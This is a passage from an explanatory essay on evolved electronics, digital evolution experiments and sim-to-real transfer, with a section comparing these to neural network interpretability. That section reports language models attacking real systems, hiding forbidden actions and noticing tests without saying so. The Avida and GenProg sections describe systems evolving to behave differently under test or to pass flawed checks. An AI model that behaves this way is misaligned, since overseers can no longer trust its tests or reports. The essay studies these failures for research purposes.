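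The property that changed during the pulse also remained unknown. Thompson and Layzell ruled out beat frequencies (slow rhythms produced by two fast oscillations), metastability (a gate staying unusually long between 0 and 1), and the chip heating itself. They guessed that some stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging, but could not confirm it. Bird and Layzell later described the mechanism only as "possibly parasitic capacitance".

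Layzell's evolved oscillators were even harder to explain. Bird and Layzell probed a typical one and ruled out beat frequencies as the explanation, but they could not say how it worked. The board's electronic switches almost certainly played an important part, but a probe could reach only the connections on either side of a switch, not the circuitry inside.

### Whether an engineer could use it

Thompson and Layzell nevertheless answered their main question, concluding that the circuit was highly unlikely to misbehave in the long term. Its gates return to fixed logic values every time the input goes high, which happens at least 1,000 times a second, so it has little opportunity to start behaving differently after days of normal running. They also concluded that analysis can sometimes remove a worry about an unconventional circuit without fully explaining how the circuit works.

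This is a good argument because it relies on the part of the circuit that Thompson and Layzell understood and doesn't require the timing mechanism. But the reset applies to logic values, and the discriminator works only because some trace of the pulse's length survives the reset. If that trace could build up over millions of cycles, the reset would not prevent a slow drift. The single-pulse tests are evidence against such a build-up, since one long pulse was enough to reverse the effect of several short ones, but those tests were brief too. The argument also doesn't cover heat, ageing or differences between chips, although they knew that the circuit performed worse on another chip of the same model.

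### A resemblance to neural network interpretability

Researchers who study trained neural networks have recently retreated, similarly, from trying to explain them completely. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer a network's computations, much as a programmer might recover readable code from a compiled program. The team at Anthropic, an AI company, long aimed to reverse-engineer models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability, the term Smith uses in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* for starting from a practical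 problem and measuring progress on it.

Thompson and Layzell had also pursued usable answers instead of a general explanation, but this similarity does not show that they influenced Lindsey. Lindsey's reasons come from recent experience with language models. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

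One of the new partial tools translates a network's internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a list of internal values in words and another to recover the values from the description. The score depends on how closely the recovered values match the originals, not directly on whether the description is true. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by independent methods, as Thompson and Layzell did with the apparent stillness of their circuit. In an audit of the model Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention it. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

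Plausible but wrong explanations are a particular danger in this field. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods can produce convincing explanations of untrained neural networks, whose connections are still random. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. Thompson and Layzell could make an unusually good comparison of this sort, because the ancestor's predecessor had the same logic diagram as the ancestor but lacked its ability. Any explanation based on the diagram alone would have fitted both circuits, and so would have been wrong.

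The comparison with neural networks fails because researchers have more access to a network than to an evolved circuit. A neural network is a calculation on a computer, and *The Story So Far*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that whoever runs it can see every neuron, every connection and which neurons are active. Researchers can read a value without disturbing it. They can also copy the network and run it again with a single value changed, whereas neither of Thompson and Layzell's copies worked. Thompson and Layzell's obstacle was a physical quantity that they could not measure, but every quantity in a network's calculation is available. These quantities are still hard to interpret, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the lists of raw numbers opaque to a human reader.

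Scale makes that difficulty worse. The discriminator had 32 working cells, few enough to examine one by one. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for studying language models, re-express a network's activity as "features" meant to be easier to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Averaging the activity over a turn of conversation reduces the number but loses detail. A judging model preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% of the time with the ordinary ones.

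Neural networks may also be easier to divide into parts than evolved circuits. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of the neuron responses have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) expects some of this work to transfer to the leading companies' models, but notes that nobody outside those companies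 can check because the models' designs are not public.

If Cammarata is right, functional decomposition is more likely to work for neural networks than Thompson and Layzell expected it to be for evolved electronics. But listing what each part does would still not explain the network. Thompson and Layzell could assign a logic function to every cell in their diagram, and this did not tell them how the circuit measured time.

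Their bounded question was also easier to settle than most questions about a language model. The discriminator had one input and two tones to distinguish, and one fact about its structure, the reset, applied to every cycle it would ever run. A language model can receive any text, and the failures that short tests miss may depend on an unusual prompt rather than a long wait. A monitor that inspects the model's internal activity can flag such a failure when it occurs, but it does not give a reason to think the failure will not occur.

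## Experiments in simulated worlds

Thompson and Layzell never identified the physical property that let their circuit measure time. In a simulated world, every property is a number in a computer's memory, so researchers can usually find out exactly how an unintended solution gets its score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects many of the best-known cases, as told by the researchers who ran the experiments.

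### Creatures that fell instead of walking

Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures in the early 1990s. Each was a set of connected blocks with a small neural network that took input from its sensors and set the force at each joint. Both the body and the network could mutate. A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation. To evolve walking, Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snakelike movements.

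When Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, they became tall and rigid, and fell over. The middle of a toppling pole moves sideways by half the pole's height, so a creature twice as tall travels twice as far without bending a joint. Some creatures also travelled further by turning somersaults. The score did not distinguish sustained movement from a single fall, so taller creatures benefited from starting with more potential energy. Sims removed that advantage by first simulating each creature without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass reached its lowest point, and only then measuring its speed. The creatures that evolved under this procedure crawled, hopped and hobbled.

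Peter Krcah had more trouble with jumping, in a different simulator. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but also a few towers that stood still and scored well because they were tall. He then scored creatures by the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. Some scores rose nearly tenfold, but when Krcah watched these creatures, none of them was jumping. Each had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

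Sims had scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part. If that means the lowest part at each moment, a somersault gains little, because another part is near the ground while the foot is up. Krcah's score tracked the block that was lowest at the start, so a creature could raise that block by turning upside down.

### Errors in physics and arithmetic

The flaw in Sims's walking experiment was in the scoring, since a tall creature would also topple in a perfect simulation. Other creatures moved in ways that no real body could. Sims's first simulator for swimming advanced the world in short steps and treated speeds and forces as constant within each step, a technique called Euler's method. It works well for slow movements but adds energy to fast ones. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per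 second and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy rises by about 0.1% over ten steps. If the weight bounces 50 times as fast, the energy grows to more than nine times its original value over the same number of steps.

Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies very quickly, and errors in the simulated physics gave them energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds. The system Sims published in 1994 used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the length of its time steps. Jumping creatures benefited from a different bug, in which the collision code threw a creature into the air when two corners of its body touched in a certain way. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* mentions a video of outtakes that show such "unexpected methods of cheating".

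Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Some robots evolved with only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force. These corrections made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which covers attempts to reproduce Sims's results on ordinary PCs, warns that off-the-shelf physics engines have deficiencies too.

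An arithmetic error had a similar effect in a 1997 experiment by Robert Feldt, who was evolving programs to control a system that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program adjusts the braking pressure on the drums. The system had to stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kg, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, without exceeding the limits of the brakes, the airframe or the pilot (Feldt, 1998, *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*).

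Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolutionary algorithm seemed to have no bugs, which suggested a fault in the simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, some programs produced forces too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator then registered no strain on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have involved enormous force in reality. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity, not zero, so their account may simplify the arithmetic.

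The experiment was part of a larger plan to make software more reliable. Feldt wanted many programs for the same job that would fail on different inputs, so that a majority vote could hide individual faults. Five runs with each of 16 combinations of settings produced 80 programs. The same simulator scored them all, which made it, in Feldt's words, "a single point of failure". If several programs exploit the same simulator error, a vote among them does not protect against it.

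### Repairs that satisfied the tests

The tool GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the method in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* as a fully automatic way to fix existing programs without a formal specification. The user supplies a set of tests, and GenProg scores each altered version of the program by the number of tests it passes.

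Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes bad repairs that passed incomplete tests. One early subject was a web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. Only five tests covered normal behaviour, such as fetching a page, and GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests. With a sixth test, it produced a good repair. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program passed by always returning an empty list, which has no items to be out of order.

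Other failures came from the way programs were tested. One set of tests compared a program's output with the correct output, stored in a text file. One version of the program deleted the file and output nothing, which passed the comparison. Many other versions then got perfect scores at once because the file was missing for them too. In another project, the limit on running time counted only processor use, so evolution produced programs that slept forever. During work on the PHP language, two layers of test software interpreted an error code differently, so a program that always crashed was recorded as passing.

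Weimer suggests asking of any test whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. Asking this would have exposed the flaw in the sorting test and the misread error code, but not the missing test for POST requests or the unprotected answer file.

### Walking without feet

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could adapt to a broken leg in under two minutes. They first used a simulator to build a large collection of gaits. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides possible solutions into categories and searches for the best one in each. Here the categories depended on the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and the best gait was the fastest.

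One category required that no foot touch the ground. The team expected it to stay empty, but the algorithm found a gait that qualified. Video showed the simulated robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. It could start upright and still qualify because the measurement excluded the first few tenths of a second.

The score and the simulator worked as intended, and only the team's expectation was wrong. The gait also suited the purpose of the collection, since a robot with damaged feet might need to move without them. The simulation alone does not show whether a physical robot could walk this way.

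### Parasites without a score

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, had no explicit fitness function. Its organisms were small programs that copied themselves in a computer's memory, and those that left more copies became more common. Ray wanted the organisms to evolve ways of exploiting one another that nobody had specified in a fitness function.

Parasites arose in Tierra. They could not copy themselves unaided and instead ran a neighbour's copying code. This let them be shorter, so they took less time to copy. Ofria and Wilke, who describe a later system called Avida, point out that a single parasite in Tierra does its host no direct harm. They compare parasites to cheaters that take advantage of the population as a whole.

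Parasites were possible because Tierra's programs could run one another's code. Ray welcomed them, but Avida's designers usually wanted to study other questions. By default, Avida's organisms cannot read or write one another's code, which rules out parasites of this sort.

### Organisms that behaved differently in a test

An organism in Avida is a program that runs on its own virtual processor. To reproduce, it sets aside some memory, copies its instructions there one by one and splits off the copy. The experimenter sets the probability that a random instruction replaces the correct one during copying. The world has a fixed number of places, so once it is full, each new organism replaces another, and programs that reproduce faster take over.

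Organisms can also get more processor time by reading in numbers, performing logical operations on them and outputting the results. The standard set-up rewards nine operations. An organism that performs one correctly runs faster in its next reproductive cycle, and so does its offspring. Avida checks only the output, not how the organism produced it.

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, was studying how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. They could benefit from performing rewarded operations and from becoming robust, so that mutations did them less damage. To study robustness alone, Ofria tried to stop replication from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused the world and ran the mutant in an isolated test environment. Avida deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent, and otherwise left it in the population.

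Replication rates were steady at first but later began to rise. Ofria was initially confused, then found that the test environment supplied the same numbers every time. Organisms had evolved to respond differently to those numbers than to others.

Published accounts disagree about what these organisms did in the test. Discover (2005), which interviewed Ofria, reports that they stopped processing numbers, so they would have earned no extra speed. Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, write that the organisms stopped replicating. Either behavior would have let them pass, because Avida deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents.

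Ofria compared this to playing dead, but it could happen without the organisms having any aim or awareness of the test. A program can compare a number it has read with another value and run different instructions depending on the result. Suppose a mutation creates a comparison that halts the program when it reads the test's numbers. The mutant does worse than its parent in the test, so Avida keeps it. It loses little or nothing in the main population, where those numbers seldom occur. Its descendants also halt in the test, which hides any later mutation that speeds them up, and the faster descendants outbreed the others. This is only one possible route, because neither account gives the actual order of mutations.

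Halting on a few particular numbers would bring no benefit in an ordinary Avida run. It became advantageous because Avida deleted every mutant that was faster in the test, so the only faster programs that could spread were those whose speed the test did not detect.

Ofria then supplied the test environment with random numbers from the same distribution as in the main population, so organisms could no longer identify the test by its numbers. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms had evolved to perform the rewarded operations only some of the time. They could use the random numbers to do this. For example, a program that performs an operation only when its first number is odd will do so about half the time. Such an organism has a 50% chance of not performing the operation during the test. If it passes, it returns to the population and gains speed from the operation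 in about half of its cycles. Since a mutation triggered the test, exact copies of the organism could then spread without being tested again.

Testing each mutant repeatedly would have only partly solved the problem. An organism that performs an operation half the time has less than one chance in 1,000 of never performing it in ten independent tests, but one that performs it 5% of the time has about a 60% chance. More tests would have removed the most obvious cases and left organisms with a rarer, less valuable version of the same behaviour.

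Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Because Avida now measured organisms in the main population, they could no longer replicate slowly only when measured. Such monitoring is practical in Avida because the software can follow every organism. It catches fast organisms later than a test before release would, which is acceptable only if they can do no serious damage before they are deleted.

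Discover's account ends with the fixed numbers and quotes Ofria as saying "I can't get them to stop adapting". The random performance and the final solution appear in the later account. Neither account gives the number of runs or lists the instructions that produced the behaviour. The case is good evidence that selection can produce organisms that behave differently in a test, and that a better test can leave a subtler form of the problem, but it does not show how often this happens.

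### Sorting the cases

In the table, a harmful surprise is one that spoiled the result for its intended purpose.

| Case | Main fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Falling creatures | Score: a fall counted as travel | Harmful |
| Twitching and vibrating creatures | Environment: errors in simulated physics | Harmful, but exposed bugs |
| Aircraft controller | Environment: an arithmetic error | Harmful, but useful for later research |
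| Empty list and missing POST requests | Score: incomplete tests | Harmful |
| Deleted answer file | Environment: programs could alter the test files | Harmful |
| Elbow walking | None | Harmless, perhaps useful |
| Parasites in Tierra | None, as there was no score to satisfy | Useful |
| Avida's organisms | Environment: the test differed from the main population | Harmful |

Lehman and colleagues place the Avida case and all the program repairs under misspecified fitness functions, which is debatable. The label is reasonable if the fitness function includes the whole procedure that produces the score. But the first two versions of Ofria's test measured the right quantity, replication rate, in the wrong conditions, so applying a different formula to the same results would not have helped.

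The harm was also often temporary. Feldt's experience led to proposals for using evolution to find software bugs, and Lehman and colleagues credit this work with helping to establish search-based software engineering. Sims and Cheney's team both improved their simulators after their creatures exploited flaws in them. But an unintended solution is useful for debugging only if someone notices it. Feldt noticed because the scores were implausibly good, and a bug that raised them by a few percent might have been missed.

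### Simulation as evidence

A simulation can provide much stronger evidence than these anecdotes. Researchers can repeat a run exactly by using the same random seed, or change one condition and run it again. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, cites the argument that complete control over evolution allows researchers to identify which selective pressures cause which traits. Winfield's examples include an experiment by Jeff Clune and colleagues on simulated neural networks that recognised patterns. The networks evolved separate modules when the score rewarded having fewer connections as well as performance, but not when it rewarded performance alone. The modular networks also adapted faster to new environments.

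Avida's developers traced the origin of a complex ability. Ofria and Wilke describe 100 populations that evolved for about 17,000 generations. In 50 of them, Avida rewarded only one difficult operation, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and needs at least 19 instructions. In the other 50, it also rewarded eight simpler operations. None of the first 50 populations evolved the difficult operation, but 23 of the second 50 did. The researchers followed each successful line of descent back to the mutation that first produced the ability. In three cases, the mutation just before it had been harmful, cutting the replication rate by as much as half. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutations, the ability disappeared.

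Thompson and Layzell could not get this sort of causal evidence from their chip. In a later version of the experiment, Ofria limited the supply of numbers that organisms could process. Discover reports that the difficult operation then evolved in every population, in about a fifth of the time. The published accounts of the surprises contain no comparable evidence, although the experimenters could often have rerun their experiments with the loophole closed and compared the results.

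A simulation's main weakness as evidence is that it contains only what somebody has programmed, including the bugs. Sims's creatures could exploit a collision error in the code, but not a draught or a radio signal, because neither existed in their world. Bird and Layzell argue from this limit that truly new sensors are practically impossible to evolve in simulation. In their view, the limit remains even if the number of sensors or the size of the controller can vary, because evolution is still choosing a stimulus from a list rather than constructing a new sensor. They compare this with the bones of the mammalian middle ear, which originated in the gill apparatus of fish and later became part of the jaw. Anyone simulating the fish would have had to model how those bones carry vibration before that property had any use in hearing.

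Avida is a possible counterexample. Its organisms came to behave differently in the test environment because the input numbers there differed, though nobody meant the numbers to reveal where an organism was. But the organisms already had an instruction for reading numbers, so they had acquired a new use for an existing input rather than a new way of sensing their surroundings.

Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could sense nutrients beneath them but not the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. In one run, an organism evolved that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. Counting made up for the missing sensor, but presumably only on a trail of that length.

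These cases count against Bird and Layzell if a new sensor only has to use an interaction that no programmer foresaw, but not if it has to use one that no programmer wrote.

Program repair is harder to classify as a simulated world, because GenProg's programs ran on real computers with files, networks and other software. Nobody had listed the answer file as something a program could use, just as nobody had listed the oscilloscope among the parts of Layzell's NOT gate. Weimer also reports programs that shut down the process that had started them, and others that emailed developers so often that Amazon, whose servers they ran on, suspected the team of sending spam. These programs could affect whatever their permissions on the machine allowed, including things the person writing the tests had not considered relevant.

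## Tests on other chips and outside the simulator

Layzell unplugged an oscilloscope and found that the NOT gate needed it. Researchers can do the same kind of test deliberately by moving a finished solution to new conditions and scoring it again. If the score falls, the solution depended on something that changed, and if it holds, the solution doesn't need the old conditions, at least within the range tried. Such a transfer test requires no theory of how the solution works, so it suits circuits that nobody can explain. But most moves change many things at once. A second chip differs slightly from the first in every delay and capacitance, so a failure there shows that the solution depends on the individual chip, but not which property it depends on.

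### Heating, cooling and moving the tone discriminator

Thompson tested the tone discriminator at different temperatures. During evolution the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31°C, and the finished circuit made no errors over that 10-degree range. Thompson then heated the chip by placing a 60-watt light bulb near it, and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 43.0°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, when it should have stayed at 5. The output for the 1 kHz tone should have been a steady 0 volts, but at 23.5°C it had brief pulses of 5 volts.

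Temperature shifted the frequencies at which the circuit switched. At 31°C, the output was a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz, which left a wide margin below the 10 kHz tone. At 43°C that margin was gone, so the frequency needed for a steady output had more than doubled within 12 degrees. A circuit that measures time by some physical property of the silicon would be expected to behave this way, since resistance, capacitance and gate delays all vary with temperature. But heating changes all of them together, so the test does not show which one is responsible.

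Thompson also loaded the final population into a different ten-by-ten region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit again did worse, but another member worked perfectly. The recovery took 2% as many generations as the original run, which suggests that most of the design carried over and only details needed adjusting.

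Gordon and Bentley report that the design did not transfer to a different FPGA either, though they do not say how much performance it lost.

### Five chips at the edges of the envelope

The quick recovery was one reason for Thompson's plan to score every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures. The chips would come from separate manufacturing batches, with small electric heat pumps controlling their temperatures, and the supply voltage would also vary. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. Thompson was not certain the plan would work, because no experiment could include every combination of conditions, but saw good reason to think that general solutions could be made easier to find than specialised ones.

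Thompson (1998) carried out a smaller version of the plan in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*. According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson first listed what affected the existing circuit: temperature, supply voltage, differences in manufacture, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output and position on the chip. The range of each factor over which the circuit had to work made up the operational envelope. Thompson then evolved the final population of the earlier experiment further on five FPGAs held at the limits of the envelope. Whitley and colleagues report that Thompson called the apparatus the Evolvatron.

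A degree of robustness evolved in four out of five cases, which is encouraging but falls short of the guarantee a manufacturer gives for a commercial chip. Testing at the limits saved effort, because a circuit that works both hot and cold will probably work in between, although an unconventional circuit might not. Gordon and Bentley think that both the algorithm and the chip's design favoured circuits that generalised. They contrast this with Miller's experiments, in which a similar pressure failed to produce circuits that generalised from some input test cases to others. A circuit that tolerates heat may therefore still give wrong answers to untested inputs. Thompson returned to the subject with Layzell two years later in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*.

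### The same tests on a newer chip

Whitley and colleagues repeated some of these tests in 2021, when they revived this kind of experiment on a modern FPGA. Their hand-built oscillator ran on all four chips they tried, but their best evolved one transferred much less well. When they loaded it onto three other chips of the same model, two produced no measurable output, and the third produced a stronger signal at a very different frequency, about 30 kHz, varying by 5 kHz either way.

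Temperature also affected the evolved circuit on its original chip. At 62°C its frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, until the output fell to 0 volts. The circuit behaved normally again when the chip cooled. After the chip was refrigerated at 7°C, the circuit took several minutes to start, by which time the chip had almost warmed to its usual temperature.

The hand-built oscillator shows that a circuit without a clock doesn't have to depend so heavily on one chip. Its frequency varied by nearly 6%, but it always oscillated. The evolved circuit had only needed to work on one chip. It was also unsteady to begin with, so its failure elsewhere is weak evidence about how well a steady evolved oscillator would transfer.

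Differences between chips also slow the search. Loading a candidate took about 3.5 seconds, and Whitley and colleagues could not save time by dividing the population among several chips, presumably because a candidate's score would have depended on which chip tested it. Thompson's scheme avoids this unfairness by testing every candidate on every chip, so the extra chips improve robustness but do not speed up the search.

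### From the simulator to silicon

Circuits can also fail to transfer between a simulator and a chip, in either direction. Stoica and colleagues explain that AND gates evolved in only one setting could fail in the other because "evolution finds the easy way out" and adapts to whatever material it has. Mixtrinsic evolution applies Thompson's remedy by scoring candidates partly in the SPICE simulator and partly on the chip.

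A SPICE model may leave out physical effects to save time, or because its writers know too little about how the manufacturer made the chip. The chip also changes with temperature, radiation and use. A simulation may also require the circuit's initial charge as an input, which nobody has measured. Hardware tests are affected by leftover charge, delays in the measuring equipment, and instruments that draw current from the circuit. A circuit evolved in simulation or on hardware can exploit any of these and lose the benefit when moved to the other.

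Stoica and colleagues preferred to add a simulator rather than more chips. If a circuit works both in SPICE and on the chip, an engineer can use SPICE to explore its behaviour under untested conditions. A circuit that works on ten chips may still fail on the eleventh, and without an accurate model nobody can analyse why. They also thought that testing every candidate over its whole operating range would be impractical except in simple cases, particularly for space and military equipment. Their argument is strongest near the tested conditions, because agreement between SPICE and the chip at room temperature does not establish that the model is right at 100°C.

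The same laboratory later had an evolved circuit manufactured. *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, by Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, reports that evolved designs do not normally work outside the narrow conditions in which they evolved, with three logic gates as examples.

| Evolved gate | Conditions during evolution | Failure under other conditions | Remedy |
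|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Inputs changed in only one order | Output fell very slowly after changes that had never been tested | Test every change of input that alters the output |
| NAND | Inputs changed within microseconds | Wrong output over seconds | Test at both timescales |
| AND | Output drove a fixed capacitor | Output voltage degraded when driving a copy of the gate | Use a copy as the load, or restrict where inputs connect |

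An engineer would assume that a NAND gate should still work if its inputs change slowly. Nobody had written this into the tests, and circuits evolved that worked only if the inputs changed before the charge inside them drained away.

The AND gate also shows that a design rule can replace a test. Its inputs led to transistor terminals that drew current from the preceding gate. When the researchers allowed inputs to connect only to the control terminals, which draw almost none, the search found gates that could drive one another in nearly a tenth of the time. Such rules exclude unusual circuits, which the Sussex group wanted to keep in the search, but using them can be much faster than repeated testing.

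With some of these precautions, the researchers evolved a population of 40 circuits in simulation for 400 generations and obtained a gate that works as NAND at one supply voltage and NOR at another. They had it manufactured, and its measured behaviour agreed well with the simulation. They describe it as the first fabricated circuit whose layout of connections came from an evolutionary search. Although selection used only the normal voltage and temperature, the circuit later passed tests with the supply 10% too high or too low, and at −20 and 200°C. Most but not all of their other gates passed similar tests. A simple logic gate probably tolerates such changes better than the tone discriminator because it does not have to measure time by an exact delay or capacitance.

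### Making the simulator unreliable

Robots are much slower to test than logic gates. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot took 65 hours to complete 100 generations of learning to avoid collisions. Simulation is faster but introduces the reality gap, the difference between how a solution performs in simulation and in the physical world. Jakobi, who was also at Sussex, proposed making most of the simulator unreliable, whereas the usual response was to make it as accurate as possible.

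The method begins with a list of the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, which Jakobi calls the base set. The simulator models these approximately and fills in everything else with arbitrary values, which change so much at random from trial to trial that a controller relying on them cannot score well consistently. The base set also varies slightly between trials, so that a successful controller has to tolerate errors in the model.

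Suppose a programmer knows only that a real sensor returns values between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The simulator still has to return particular values. It could always return 7, or spread the values evenly across the range, but either pattern would be made up, and a controller might come to depend on it. If the pattern changes from trial to trial, a controller can rely only on the range, which is real.

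Adding constant noise does not have the same effect. In an earlier experiment by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, the simulator had more noise than the real robot, at the same level in every trial. The evolved controllers used this noise, much as Ofria's digital organisms exploited random test numbers, and they failed badly on the robot. To prevent this, Jakobi varied the noise level between trials.

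Jakobi tested the method with a Khepera, a robot less than 6 cm across, in a T-shaped maze. A light shone from one side of the first corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards the side where the light had been. The simulation, about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers, modelled an endless straight corridor instead of the maze. The robot's infrared sensors reached only about 8 cm, so they would respond the same way in both almost everywhere. The readings would differ at the junction, so Jakobi treated them there as something the controller must not rely on.

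Jakobi reports that the controllers worked very robustly in the real maze. Controllers for another robot, which had to use a camera to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle, also worked very robustly in reality, according to Jakobi. Jakobi counted a transfer as successful if the robot reliably did the task, whether or not it moved as it had in simulation. This criterion is sensible for an engineer, though Jakobi concedes it can be somewhat subjective. Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* describes applying the approach to a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors.

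The method has two drawbacks. If the simulator varies too much, no reliable controller evolves. And a controller cannot use a helpful feature of the real world that the programmer omitted or randomised. Jakobi acknowledges this second drawback and cites Thompson's hardware as a beautiful example of what unrestricted evolution can do in the physical world. Jakobi and Thompson, both at Sussex, had taken opposite approaches to the fact that selection favours designs that use whatever is reliably present.

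### Measuring the gap

In 2013, Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux described another approach, which uses a few physical tests to find where the simulator is wrong. Their search favours controllers that score well in simulation and have high transferability, meaning that their simulated and real behaviour match closely. It runs a few controllers on the robot, measures how far each departs from its simulation, and uses the results to estimate the mismatch for untested controllers that behave similarly. About ten physical experiments were enough to find good controllers for a four-legged walking robot and for a small wheeled robot.

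This approach does not require anyone to list the simulator's errors in advance. If simulated robots walk by exploiting a collision error, a physical test of one such gait will reveal a large mismatch with the simulation and steer the search away from similar gaits, even if nobody identifies the error. The approach can still misjudge a controller that resembles the tested ones but depends on a different fault. The search also avoids controllers that would work on the robot for reasons the simulator leaves out.

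Sometimes the simulator is good enough for nearly the whole search. NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in March 2006, used antennas that evolved in simulation. Each was a few centimetres of wire bent into an irregular shape that an engineer would be unlikely to draw. To allow for small manufacturing errors, the designers scored each candidate several times with slight random changes to its shape and used the worst score. When the planned orbit changed, the first design no longer met the requirements, so they evolved another. They built and measured prototypes before launch.

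The antenna was a favourable case because engineers can calculate how radio waves behave around a few pieces of wire much more accurately than how a foot slips on a floor, and because it had no moving parts or controller. The random changes dealt with the main remaining difference between the simulated and real wire, which was its exact shape.

### Domain randomisation

Robot learning researchers now use a method very similar to Jakobi's, called domain randomisation. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images. They gave the images random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions instead of trying to make them realistic. They reasoned that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look to the network like one more variation. The network could locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Other groups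 applied the same idea to walking and handling objects by randomising quantities such as mass, friction and delay.

Jakobi's method and domain randomisation both vary what the solution should not depend on, and neither requires a realistic simulator. Jakobi treated the base set differently from everything else, whereas domain randomisation often means choosing a range for each setting of an existing simulator. Domain randomisation also usually uses reinforcement learning or another way of training a neural network instead of evolution.

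Jakobi suggested in 1997 that the techniques might be useful outside evolutionary robotics, but this does not show that later researchers took them from Jakobi. Anyone who trains a robot in a simulator and sees it fail in the laboratory has a reason to vary the simulator, so the idea could easily have arisen more than once. Influence is much better documented within evolvable hardware, where Stoica and colleagues discuss Thompson's use of several chips when explaining their own methods. Jakobi likewise credits Husbands and Harvey with the idea of varying the base set slightly.

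Domain randomisation was still in common use in 2026. *Noise is all you need to bridge the sim-to-real locomotion gap* (2026), by the robot developer Menlo, lists more domain randomisation among the industry's usual responses to the reality gap, along with better models of contact and friction. Developers also run the same controller in two different simulators to see whether the results agree. Both simulators may still omit the same thing, as may SPICE and a second circuit simulator.

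### A simulator learned from data

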